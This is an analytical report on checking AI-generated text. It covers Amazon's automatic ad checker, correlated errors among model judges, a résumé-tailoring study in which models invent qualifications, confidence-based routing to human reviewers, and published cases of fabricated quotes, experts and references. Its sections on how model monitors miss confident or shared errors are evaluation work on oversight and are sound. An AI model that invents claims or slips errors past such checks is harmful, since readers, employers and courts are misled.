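In an online test, the generated advertisements received 8% more clicks than template advertisements on mobile devices and 9% more on desktop computers, mainly because they appeared more often. The share of viewers who clicked did not change significantly, although the study's abstract describes the increase as a higher click-through rate.

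### Amazon's automatic checker

The team also built a checker to replace the reviewers. Its rules screen for unsafe language, mentions of sales and repetitive texts. A model judge then scores each text from 0 to 5 for relevance and for generality, meaning it doesn't focus too narrowly on one product or group of customers.

The checker agreed with the reviewers on 89.57% of the texts, which the study calls substantial alignment. A program that accepted every text would have agreed with them on 97.21%. The checker discarded 8.90% of all texts although the reviewers had accepted them, and passed another 1.53% that the reviewers had rejected. The reviewers rejected only 2.79% in total, so the checker passed more than half of the texts they had rejected.

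The 1.53% that the study calls a false positive rate is a share of all texts. The checker caught 45% of the advertisements the reviewers had rejected, but "false positive rate" normally means the share of bad texts that get through, so anyone who read it that way would think the checker caught more than 98% of the bad advertisements.

Raising the minimum scores produced a stricter checker. In this table, the last two columns follow from the study's figures:

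| Minimum relevance and generality | Passed, but reviewers rejected | Discarded, but reviewers accepted | Share of reviewers' rejections caught | Reviewers' rejections among passed texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 2.79% | 0% | 0% | 2.79% |
| 2 and 3 | 1.53% | 8.90% | 45% | 1.70% |
| 3 and 3 | 1.41% | 15.25% | 49% | 1.69% |
| 4 and 3 | 0.97% | 35.27% | 65% | 1.54% |

The strictest setting caught more bad texts but discarded over a third of the model's texts. The texts it passed were hardly better. Reviewers had rejected 1.54% of them instead of 1.70%, because the setting removed good texts at almost as high a rate as bad ones. Giving the judge more information helped more than a stricter threshold did. When the judge had only the keyword and the advertisement, the texts it discarded but reviewers had accepted made up 35.42% of all texts. Adding product data reduced this to 18.61%,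 and adding the generality score reduced it to 8.90%, with almost no change in the bad texts it passed.

The support-checker leaderboard uses balanced accuracy, which gives a checker that accepts everything a score of only 50%. Amazon's checker scores about 68% at its most lenient setting in the table. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 texts, 83 of which broke a policy. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the other texts, while the second caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second judge has higher ordinary accuracy (90% against 85%), but the first has higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%). Collot and colleagues wanted judges for comparing models, though, and a shop for which discarded drafts are expensive might still prefer the second.

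Cohen's kappa, another common measure, subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that 85% agreement on one benchmark corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Kappa for Amazon's checker works out at about 0.16. That may understate how well the checker performs. Collot and colleagues point out that kappa can fall towards zero when one kind of text is rare, even if the checker handles that kind well.

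According to the study, using the checker instead of people makes evaluation 200 times cheaper and 42 times faster. The study doesn't break these figures down, so it is unclear whether they account for the human labels needed to set the thresholds, or for the roughly 13,000 discarded texts that reviewers had accepted. Amazon can replace a discarded advertisement cheaply. But if people re-read everything the checker rejected, they would read about a tenth of the texts, and evaluation would be only about nine times cheaper.

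### Updating the judge's prompt

Marketing priorities and policies change, so the team also developed a way to update the judge's prompt. Software picks a small set of advertisements, for example those for 1,000 of a day's 20 million keywords, and people label them. A stronger model compares the labels with the judge's scores, reports on the disagreements and proposes new criteria and thresholds. The process repeats until the results stop improving, and experts review the final version before anyone uses it.

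The researchers simulated this with earlier human labels. The original prompt agreed with the labels on 68.39% of the test texts, and the updated prompts on 66.89% to 72.69%, depending on how the software picked the examples. The researchers don't give the number of test texts, but the error shares they report all fit a total of 174. With so few texts, differences of this size could be due to chance.

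The result for thresholds is clearer. Agreement was 51.72% with the thresholds that the stronger model proposed, and 66.67% to 71.26% with those that experts suggested. The model could suggest sensible criteria, such as separate scores for clarity and accuracy, but could not reliably set the score below which an advertisement should be stopped. The researchers recommend testing thresholds on labelled texts and keeping people in charge of them.

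### When the human labels are wrong

All these agreement figures compare the checker with reviewers who probably missed more than half of the faulty texts. Choi and colleagues note that when labels are faulty, such figures measure agreement with the people who labelled the texts more than they measure whether the checker is correct.

The study treats the 8.90% of texts that only the checker rejected as unnecessary losses. But by the calculation above, the reviewers accepted faulty texts amounting to 2.92% of the total. If the checker caught all of those, a third of its supposed mistakes were correct. If it caught none, every one was a real loss. Combining each possibility with the most and least favourable reading of the texts that both rejected gives these limits:

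| | Best case for the checker | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 85% | 9% |
| Residual error rate | 0.8% | 5.0% |

Neither extreme is likely. But the reviewers left errors in about 3% of the texts they approved, and publishing everything would have left errors in 4.9%. So we can't tell from the study's figures whether the checker was better than the reviewers, or even better than no check.

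Medical researchers face this problem when they evaluate a new test against an older, imperfect one. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) re-examined a rapid COVID-19 test that appeared to miss 15.4% of infections when compared with laboratory PCR tests. If PCR detects only 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, the rapid test actually missed between 20% and 23.9%. It looked better than it was because the two tests tended to miss the same people.

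A checker can likewise look better than it is if it tends to miss the same errors as the reviewers, as a classifier trained on their decisions probably will. If its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, errors in the reviewers' labels can make it look worse than it is, because the errors that only it found don't count in its favour.

Human annotators can miss many errors in long texts. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had annotators, including medical professionals and students, look for factual errors in chatbot answers to medical questions. GPT-5 then searched the same answers. Medical experts ruled on 834 sections. In nearly all of these, either the annotators had disagreed with each other or GPT-5 had flagged a section that an annotator had not. The experts found errors in 703 sections. On average, the annotators had marked about 586 of those 703 as free of errors, and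 GPT-5 had missed 173.

Those sections were in dispute, so the miss rates don't apply to the answers as a whole. The experts were also an imperfect reference, since pairs who judged the same section disagreed 19% of the time.

The most informative next step for Amazon's checker would be to re-check a sample of the 8.90% of texts that only the checker rejected. The re-checkers should have the full product data but not the earlier verdicts. They would also need a sample of the texts that both the checker and the reviewers accepted, because only those texts can contain errors that both missed.

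## Combining prompt instructions, automatic checks and reviewers

The value of a second check, such as a reviewer after an automatic checker, depends largely on how often it catches errors that the first misses. JD.com applied rules before human screening and Amazon combined rules with a model judge, but neither company reported how often its checks missed the same errors.

### What a second check adds

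Suppose two checks read every draft, and the organisation publishes a draft only if both accept it. The first check misses a share m₁ of faulty drafts and the second misses a share m₂. The share that gets past both is:

```
independent misses:  m₁ × m₂
correlated misses:   m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]
```

The correlation ρ (rho) is zero if the checks' misses are unrelated. It is positive if they tend to miss the same drafts, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. This table shows the result when both checks miss 40% of faulty drafts:

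| ρ | Faulty drafts that both checks miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4% | 90% |
| 0 | 16% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% |

In a test on raw drafts, the second check would catch 60% of errors in every row. But if ρ is 0.5, it catches only 30% of the errors that reach it, because the first check has already removed most of the errors that the second is good at finding. An organisation should therefore test a second check on drafts that the first has passed.

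Two checks can be negatively correlated when they look for different things, as when a rule compares numbers and a judge assesses meaning.

Adding the second check also stops more sound drafts. If each check wrongly stops 5% of sound drafts, independently of the other, together they stop nearly 10%. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026), which concerns harmful requests rather than accuracy, reports that a second check blocked seven replies to harmful requests and six to harmless ones.

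### How often models make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, much as a support checker does, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people per item. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. With correlations in that range, between 20% and 30% of faulty drafts in the example above would pass both checks.

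All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli estimates that the nine votes contained as much information as 2.2 independent votes, using the standard formula 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), where 0.39 is the correlation between the models. With the same correlation, a panel of a hundred models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent votes. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other datasets, the best single model was more accurate than the panel.

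The correlation is only a rough guide to how often two current checkers would miss the same error in a product description. These models date from 2024 and 2025, people disagree about many of the items, and the correlation covers all wrong verdicts, including false alarms. But newer models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more similar errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

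*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* examined reviews of 82 scientific papers, comparing each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper. Both criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, 3% of pairs from two human reviewers, and 5% of pairs from a human and an AI.

Part of that gap comes from the length of the reviews. The AI reviewers could list at most five criticisms and averaged about four, while the human reviewers averaged nearly nine. If two reviewers share two criticisms, they match on 2 of 16 possible pairs of criticisms (12.5%) when each lists four, but on only 2 of 64 (3%) when each lists eight. The figures also cover only the problems reviewers raised, not the errors they missed.

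Another result from the same study comes closer to measuring shared misses. A single AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the human reviewers' criticisms on average, and three together raised 46.3%. Three would have raised about 61% if their misses had been independent, so the second and third reviewers helped, but less than their individual scores would suggest.

Pooling several models' findings can still catch more errors. In Litvak's test, all the systems together found 22 more planted errors than the best one alone. A majority vote would have discarded any error that only one system found. But a publisher that acts on every finding also has to deal with every system's false alarms.

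### The résumé experiment

Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, compared a prompt instruction with a human reviewer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tailored ten invented résumés to two job advertisements each, one a close match and one more of a stretch. It rewrote each résumé for each advertisement three times under each of three conditions, making 180 runs.

In the first condition, the prompt neither encouraged nor forbade invention. In the second, it included strict factual rules against adding unsupported claims, upgrading qualifiers, or presenting experience in one field as experience in another. In the third, the model used the ordinary prompt, and Takano then corrected the draft by hand.

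Takano had one list of every claim in the original résumé and another of plausible qualifications the candidate lacked. The written procedure began with checking numbers and credentials and ended with checking each requirement in the job advertisement. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from another developer, counted the unsupported claims as findings, including altered details and dropped qualifiers.

| Condition | Outputs with at least one unsupported claim | Findings per output |
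|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 96.7% | 6.80 |
| Strict instruction | 50.0% | 0.92 |
| Ordinary prompt, before human review | 96.7% | 6.88 |
| The same outputs after human review | 75.0% | 2.82 |

The strict instruction reduced findings by 86%. The outputs kept 99.2% of the original claims, so the reduction did not come from leaving things out. The instruction eliminated both invented names and missing qualifiers. Most of the remaining findings (40 of about 55) were new claims, even though the prompt explicitly forbade them.

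The review reduced findings by 59%, but the effect depended on the type of error:

| Type of error | Before review | After review | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity, such as a name | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Qualification on the list of absent ones | 47 | 14 | 70.2% |
| Altered claim | 94 | 34 | 63.8% |
| Dropped qualifier | 22 | 10 | 54.5% |
| Other new claim | 244 | 111 | 54.5% |

Reviewers can easily spot an invented name when the original résumé had no name, but it is much harder to notice that the word "basic" is missing before a skill, as with the kettle's missing warranty condition. Only 14 of the 58 outputs with unsupported claims were free of them after the review.

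The reviewer did better on one kind of error that the procedure targeted directly. As a trap, each advertisement asked for something the candidate lacked. The share of outputs implying that the candidate met this requirement fell from 47% before review to 2% afterwards, compared with 5% under the strict instruction. This is some evidence for checklists that name specific items.

The difference between 50.0% and 75.0%, which favours the instruction over the reviewer, could be due to chance. The study's author was also its only reviewer, and someone else might have caught more errors or fewer. Takano suggests that an unaided reviewer is easy to outperform, but few recruiters would have the help of a prepared list of the errors a model is likely to make.

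The measurements are uncertain too. The résumés were synthetic, and a model counted the findings. Takano checked 20 of the model's verdicts, and 18 proved correct after a second look at the disputed cases. An output counted as faulty if it contained even one small embellishment, so the 75.0% figure does not measure how many résumés would seriously mislead an employer.

A newer model, Claude Fable 5, did only slightly better with the ordinary prompt. It made unsupported claims in 18 of 20 outputs (90.0%), with an average of 4.65 per output, though it invented no names. Takano did not test it with the strict instruction, so the study doesn't show how much the instruction would help a newer model.

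### Using the instruction and the reviewer together

Takano recommends combining the strict instruction with the reviewer but did not test the combination, so its effect can only be estimated. The strict instruction alone left 0.92 findings per output. If the reviewer removed each type of error at the same rate as before, that would fall to about 0.4. This reduction would be slightly less than the earlier 59%, because new claims, which the reviewer often missed, would make up a larger share of the findings.

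In the study, 76% of faulty outputs were still faulty after review. Applying that rate to the 50.0% gives 38% of outputs with at least one unsupported claim. This is probably too high, because a faulty output would start with about two findings instead of seven, so the reviewer would be more likely to catch all of them. If the reviewer caught each finding independently at the rates in the table, the figure would be at most about 32%.

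Both estimates assume that the reviewer stays equally careful when there are fewer errors to find, and that new claims in drafts written under the strict instruction are no harder to spot than those in other drafts. If either assumption is wrong, more errors will remain than estimated.

Takano also equates the fall from 6.80 to 0.92 findings with an "86% reduction in review burden". This would be true only if reviewers spent all their time correcting errors. They don't know where the errors are, so they still have to read the whole résumé and compare each claim with the original. If reading and comparing took ten minutes and each correction took 30 seconds, the total would fall from 13.4 minutes to about 10.5, a saving of 22%.

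### Sending uncertain drafts to people

Routing saves more time because people don't have to read every draft. A checker scores each draft. Software publishes the drafts with very high scores and rejects those with very low ones, and people read the rest.

Errors can still reach readers in drafts that nobody read and in drafts whose reviewer missed the error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, includes both cases in its definition of a routing policy. It recommends choosing a threshold that sends reviewers no more documents than they have time to read, and measuring how often they accept known machine errors.

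Routing worked well for a model that transcribes handwritten land records, as described in *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026). Staff look at every page, but more thoroughly when the model's confidence is low. A field's confidence is the probability of its least likely token, and a page's confidence is that of its least confident field. In a test, 2,702 pages reached the confidence threshold of 0.99, and only 19 of them were wrong. The rule sent 97.2% of all wrong pages to full review.

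The same threshold saved little work on a second type of record. Only 0.6% of pages reached 0.99 for the owner's details, so nearly every record needed a full review.

Routing by confidence probably works better for transcription than for writing. An illegible word has several likely readings, which lowers the model's confidence in each. When the model invents a boiling time for a kettle description, its confidence may stay high because so many kettle descriptions include one.

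### When the checker is confidently wrong

Routing fails when a checker gives a faulty draft a high score, because no person will review the draft. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, using six models and 9,852 labelled texts. Five were decision models, which return a verdict and its probability instead of written text. The sixth, GPT-6 Sol, is a general language model that stated its own probabilities.

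Suppose that a publisher accepts every verdict with a confidence of at least 0.9 and has people decide the rest. The last two columns follow from the study's figures for three of the models:

| Model | Verdicts with confidence of at least 0.9 | Share of verdicts sent to people | Share of the model's errors sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 88% | 12% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65% | 35% | 53% |
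| Clef | 25% | 75% | 90% |

Routing sends reviewers 12% of GPT-6 Sol's verdicts. This is better than choosing verdicts at random, which would send them only about 12% of its errors, but more than two thirds of its errors still never reach a reviewer. With Clef, reviewers receive 90% of the errors, but they also have to check three quarters of the verdicts.

A model's confidence can be almost useless for judging whether its answers are correct on a particular task. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), the decision model Jev labelled texts for empathy. It had a confidence of at least 0.9 for 78% of the texts, but only 38.3% of those labels were correct.

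The problem may grow as models improve. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) argues that as models get better at expressing uncertainty, the errors that remain are mostly confident ones, which uncertainty scores are worst at detecting.

Sending doubtful cases to a second model costs less than sending them to people, but it doesn't catch the first model's confident errors, because those are never sent on. The second model might agree with them even if it saw them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three language models judged 84 of Jev's most confident mistakes and repeated its wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. Passing doubtful cases to these models improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

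Liu and colleagues had somewhat better results when they passed the strongest decision model's doubtful cases to weaker ones. Accuracy, averaged over faulty and sound texts, rose by 1.9 to 3.3 points for factual errors and unsupported claims, and by at most 0.7 points for contradictions and broken instructions.

The amount of human work can also be hard to control. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of AI agents in business, calculated what share of cases people would have to review to meet three reliability targets. For Claude Opus 5, the share rose from 0.8% to 22.4% and then 37.9% as the target increased. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 100% at the two higher targets. Some models report only a few distinct confidence values, so a slightly stricter threshold can send a large group of cases to human review at once.

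The same study suggests that the kind of answer can indicate whether it is right better than the agent's confidence does. Across all the agents, "yes" verdicts were right 85.6% of the time, while verdicts that a case was medically ambiguous were right only 33.6% of the time. The agents' average confidence differed much less, at 89% and 80% respectively. A shop could therefore send every draft that mentions a warranty to a person, whatever its confidence score.

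Routing can also direct people to part of a text, which carries the same risk as highlighting doubtful claims. *PremiseCheck* (2026) ranked the comments in reviews of scientific papers by how suspicious they looked. Reading the three most suspicious comments for each paper would have revealed an error for only 40% of the papers whose reviews contained one.

Routing makes random re-checks of published texts more important, because without them nobody would learn if the checker made high-confidence errors on texts about a new product line.

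### Human approval during the work

Organisations can also involve people earlier in the process. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes the experiment in AI-assisted economics research that the Columbia newsletter reported. In 100 runs, AI agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 did everything from choosing a research question to drafting the paper. In another 100, fixed code prepared the data and calculated the results, and a person had to approve the question, the method and the final paper.

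The critical failure rates given earlier, 72% for the unconstrained runs and 16% for the structured ones, come from three experts who did not know which system had produced each paper. Fabrications, such as nonexistent references, were the main failure in 21 unconstrained runs and three structured ones.

The two systems differed in both the human approval and the fixed code. Zhu and colleagues separated these in a further 80 runs, 20 for each combination:

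| Share of runs with a critical failure | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Fixed code alone halved the failure rate, from 70% to 35%, and human approval alone reduced it to 45%. Together they reduced it to 20%, close to the 22.5% expected if they worked independently (70% × 35/70 × 45/70). Zhu and colleagues see tentative signs that the two reinforce each other, because removing both raised the failure rate by 50 percentage points, while removing human approval alone raised it by 15 and removing fixed code alone by 25. But independent measures would produce a similar pattern, and with 20 runs per group, all of these differences are imprecise.

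The 16% failure rate also depends on counting a run as a success if the person refused to approve a flawed paper. This makes sense as a measure of what reaches readers, but it doesn't show how many runs produced a usable paper. In 35 of the 100 structured runs, the method could not credibly establish cause and effect, yet only 16 runs counted as failures. The person presumably withheld most of the other flawed papers. If they withheld 19, then 16 of the 81 approved papers, or about 20%, were faulty.

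One run shows how the code and the person worked together. The system compared rural and urban residents to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation. Fixed code showed that the two groups had already been diverging before the scheme began, which made the comparison unreliable. The model's early drafts played this down, but later rounds of review made the problem explicit, and the person refused to approve the paper.

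### Feeding reviewers' findings back into the prompt

A reviewer who deletes the same invented boiling time from fifty kettle descriptions has found a fault in the prompt. eBay's system for dispute documents, described earlier, makes such corrections automatically. Agaram Sundar and Morabia explain the procedure:

1. Fixed tests, an automated judge and human reviewers record what is wrong with a document.
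2. Software matches each fault to the part of the prompt that deals with it, such as the instructions about titles, dates or the roles of buyer and seller.
3. It changes only that part, using wording from a tested library, and checks the new prompt against eBay's requirements.
4. It tries the new prompt on some later cases and uses it more often if the results are good.

Document titles repeatedly emphasised that the buyer had received an item when the dispute was about a defect. Changing the prompt's title instructions can prevent this in later documents without affecting how the prompt handles dates or amounts.

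Agaram Sundar and Morabia compared seven versions of the system on the same 600 cases. Five of them show what the feedback added:

| Version | Documents flagged for issues | Documents that passed the guardrail checks | Cases won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 15.3% | 68.7% | 34.7% |
| Manual changes based on human feedback | 14.2% | 70.7% | 37.2% |
| Automatic changes, judge's feedback only | 9.2% | 76.5% | 41.3% |
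| Automatic changes, human feedback only | 5.5% | 79.0% | 42.2% |
| Automatic changes, both kinds of feedback | 5.2% | 78.8% | 45.7% |

Human feedback reduced flagged issues much more than the judge's feedback did. Adding the judge's feedback to the human feedback barely changed the number of flagged cases (31 instead of 33) but raised the share of cases won.

The 5.2% is not the rate of errors that remain. About a fifth of the documents from the full system still failed the guardrail checks, and flags may undercount problems. In a separate set of 770 reviews, about three quarters contained written comments but only a tenth had a formal flag. Another limitation is that the study compared versions on matched cases, not in a randomised test on live traffic.

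A shop could use the same approach without the automation by logging each correction by type, changing the prompt when a type recurs, and comparing the old and new prompts on the same products. Where possible, it should also add a rule, because the model may not follow the new instruction every time. But feedback corrects only errors that someone notices. If reviewers keep overlooking a missing safety note, for example, nobody will know to change the prompt.

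## Errors that reached readers in journalism, research and court filings

Sometimes every check fails, and a reader is the first to notice an error. Cases from 2025 and 2026 show how this happens, although it is often unclear which model someone used or what they asked it to do.

### A summary printed as a quotation

On 14 April 2026, the New York Times falsely quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. Pixel Envy's blog post *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* notes that the article dated the remark to a speech in March and also appeared in print.

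In a correction that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, the editors wrote that the reporter, the paper's Canada bureau chief, "should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned". It is unclear whether an editor had asked where the quotation came from.

Quotations are among the easiest claims to check, because a program can search the transcript of a speech for the exact words. A model judge might have done worse. If asked whether the sentence attributed to Poilievre reflected his views, it could reasonably have answered yes, because the sentence summarized them.

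A reader seems to have spotted the error in the New York Times article. Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, a repost of an article from the Canadian magazine The Walrus, traces the discovery to a reply to the reporter's social media post on 15 April. The Times corrected its article on 1 May, using Poilievre's actual words from a speech in April.

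The paper later sent all its freelancers a reminder of its AI policy, which Pugliese reproduced in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*. The paper described the email as a periodic reminder, so it may not have been a response to the error. It would be an odd response, because the reporter was not a freelancer. Like a prompt instruction, a reminder may change the writing but doesn't check the result.

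### Experts who don't exist

Within two months, News-USA Today, a self-described independent news website, quoted five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. It quoted one of them in a story about an Alabama family whose son was missing in Japan.

EFF itself noticed the quotations, and its employee Josh Richman described them on the technology blog Techdirt in June 2026. He linked them to a wider trend of media companies generating news with AI because it costs less than paying journalists. His phrase "hallucinating or fabricating" leaves open whether a model or a person invented the experts. Comparing the names with EFF's staff list would have exposed all five, but evidently nobody did this or nobody acted on the result.

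### References to articles that don't exist

In May 2026, the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial on academic freedom by its two editors and its deputy editor. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted it on 12 November, according to *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026) on Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research. The site had earlier reported that at least nine of the editorial's 31 references were faulty. Some of the cited articles did not exist, and others had the wrong journal or authors.

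The publisher had asked the three authors for details to verify the references, but their replies did not resolve the problem. Fake references are a common sign of AI use, but nobody has shown that AI produced these. It is also unclear who, if anyone, checked the editorial before publication. Its authors were the people who would normally send back a doubtful manuscript, so it may never have had an independent reader.

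Even a brief check would probably have found a problem, since someone who looked up five of the 31 references at random would have had about an 85% chance of finding at least one of the nine faulty ones. If only one reference had been faulty, the chance would have been 16%. Journals should therefore look up every reference, and software can do most of that work.

Authors sometimes plan a check and then lose track of it. In March 2026, Retraction Watch reported that a librarian had found false references in a psychologist's paper. The psychologist had used AI and other tools to redraft the paper, and each round added invented sources. She deleted some and kept others "to verify later", in case they were real but hard to find. By her account, she then submitted the wrong draft. If she had marked each unverified reference in the text, she or the journal might have noticed the marks before publication.

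An author can also check too early. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, a Chinese newspaper interview by 林 (2026), Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, described using a chatbot to polish a commentary. He verified its citations because he knew that models invent them. The journal's editor still questioned one, which turned out to be fake and never reached readers. The chatbot may have added it after Topaz had checked the others. Every AI edit produces a new draft, so the final check has to come after the last edit.

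### A brief that two law firms didn't check

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance case, two law firms represented the plaintiff. A lawyer at one firm used AI tools to prepare an outline that contained legal citations. Lawyers at the other firm copied the material into a brief without knowing that it came from AI. Nobody at either firm checked the citations.

In a May 2025 order, Michael Wilner, a court-appointed official deciding a dispute over evidence, wrote that a brief's argument had seemed persuasive, so he looked up the decisions it cited and could not find two of them. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way.

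When Wilner asked about the two missing decisions, the lawyers removed them and resubmitted the brief with other invented material still in it. Fixing only the errors that someone has pointed out can make a text look more reliable than it is. The lawyers should have looked up the other 25 citations once Wilner had questioned two. Wilner rejected the brief, denied the request it supported and ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

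### Complaints that are not about accuracy

Lists of AI scandals often mix factual errors with other complaints. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, a running list for the trade publication Press Gazette, includes the Poilievre quotation alongside these cases:

| Publication | Complaint |
|---|---|
| Mississippi Free Press | An AI-written column by a fake author, exposed when the name on the invoice didn't match |
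| Wired | A purported freelancer, exposed in the same way |
| Crikey | A real writer used ChatGPT for editing, against the site's policy |
| Sydney Morning Herald | An academic admitted using AI to write an article |

Policy Options (2026), a Canadian magazine, likewise removed an article because it could not resolve doubts about the contributor's identity.

These cases show that comparing a draft with its sources does not reveal who wrote it. They are not evidence that an accuracy check failed, because the complaints concern identity, disclosure or company policy, and an article can be accurate even if its author used ChatGPT against the rules. The publishers still had good reasons to act, since readers are entitled to know who wrote an opinion column and someone who invents a name may invent facts too.

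### Why a list of cases gives no error rate

A list of scandals includes only some of the faulty texts that reached readers and omits the total number published, so it cannot give a residual error rate. Nobody counts the AI-assisted articles that were correct, and publishers often don't disclose which articles were written with AI's help. Ten scandals in a year could mean that AI-assisted journalism is very unreliable, or that newspapers also published a million sound AI-assisted articles.

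The cases are also unrepresentative. Outsiders found most of these errors because they could check them. A reader can look up a politician's speech, and EFF knows who its own staff are. But if an article gives the wrong date for a council meeting, perhaps no reader will notice or care enough to complain. Prominent publications also attract more scrutiny, so the New York Times will appear on such lists more often than a small website with a higher error rate.

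Knowing the total number of texts is not enough to calculate an error rate if nobody has checked them all. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts based on results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew one manuscript because of a sign error and two others that depended on it, Retraction Watch reported. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases only to clarify a statement or update a citation. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but they include only the problems OpenAI had acted on after one day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, expected people to find more.

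### Wikipedia articles checked by hand

Wiki Education runs programmes that teach people, mostly university students, to edit Wikipedia. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) describes a review of all 3,078 new articles that participants had created since 2022. Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, flagged 178 of them (5.8%), none from before the launch of ChatGPT. In the summer of 2025, about half of the organisation's staff spent a month checking those 178 articles by hand.

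More than two thirds of the flagged articles, at least 119, failed verification, which means that they cited a real and relevant source that did not contain the information. In most flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. Only 7% of the flagged articles, or about 12, had invented sources, which the staff had expected to find.

Checking only whether each source exists would have flagged about 12 articles and missed more than 100 others with unsupported claims. Most of the text Wiki Education removed had looked acceptable on a quick read. When its staff proposed deleting some of the worst articles, other Wikipedia editors reversed several of the proposals.

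The finding that two thirds of the flagged articles contained unsupported claims cannot be extended to all AI-assisted articles. Pangram might not flag a chatbot's draft that someone rewrote after reading the sources, so the flagged articles probably include a disproportionate share of text that people pasted in unread. They also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better. Students misread sources too, but staff did not check the other 2,900 articles, so there is no comparison with what students write themselves.

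In the review, at least 119 of the 3,078 articles, or about 4%, contained claims that their sources did not support. The true share is higher if any of the unflagged articles also contained such claims.

In the autumn of 2025, Wiki Education began running participants' edits through Pangram almost as soon as they made them and automatically emailing those whose text was flagged. Staff removed flagged text from live articles. To restore it, a participant now has to quote the passage in the source that supports each claim. Pangram therefore only selects text for a closer look. The quotation requirement is a demanding check because participants have to open the source to meet it.

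In that first term, 5% of participants added flagged text to live articles, compared with the 25% or so that Wiki Education had expected from the earlier trend. Without a control group, it is uncertain how much of the difference was due to the new process. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), an update from July, reports that the share of student content flagged by Pangram had fallen to just above 10% from a peak in spring 2025. The organisation has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses, so the fall may reflect some students learning to disguise chatbot text as well as others no longer using it.

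### Are invented references disappearing?

On 28 November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The likely source is a Stanford study by Queen and Zou (2026), *The shelf life of LLM findings*, which retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 newer models. One was a 2023 finding that 55% of the citations were fake in short literature reviews written by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, although some models still do. Turner's (2026) commentary on the study, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, puts the rate for the most advanced models at or approaching zero.

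The published literature does not show this improvement yet. After the episode with the commentary, Topaz led an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, which appeared in The Lancet in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the team checked 97 million citations and found more than 4,000 fabricated ones in nearly 3,000 papers. The share of affected papers rose steeply:

| Published | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Share |
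|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 0.04% |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 0.22% |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 0.36% |

Both findings can be true. Topaz told 林 that a biomedical paper usually takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so most papers from early 2026 must have been written with models from 2025 or earlier. People also keep using old or weak models after better ones appear. If the newest models have solved the problem, the rate in published papers should start to fall during 2027.

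Reference errors may persist even if AI tools stop introducing them. At the time of the audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had not been corrected or retracted, and other papers were citing them. An author who copies a reference from one of these papers without looking it up will spread the error even without using AI.

The audit used software, including a language model, to screen the references, and independent reviewers validated the results. Topaz gives the system's accuracy as 91%. This is presumably the share of flagged references that the reviewers confirmed as fake. It cannot be the share of all references judged correctly, because a 9% error rate across 97 million references would mean almost nine million wrong verdicts. If 9% of the flagged references were real, the totals are slightly too high, but a steady share of false alarms would not explain the rise.

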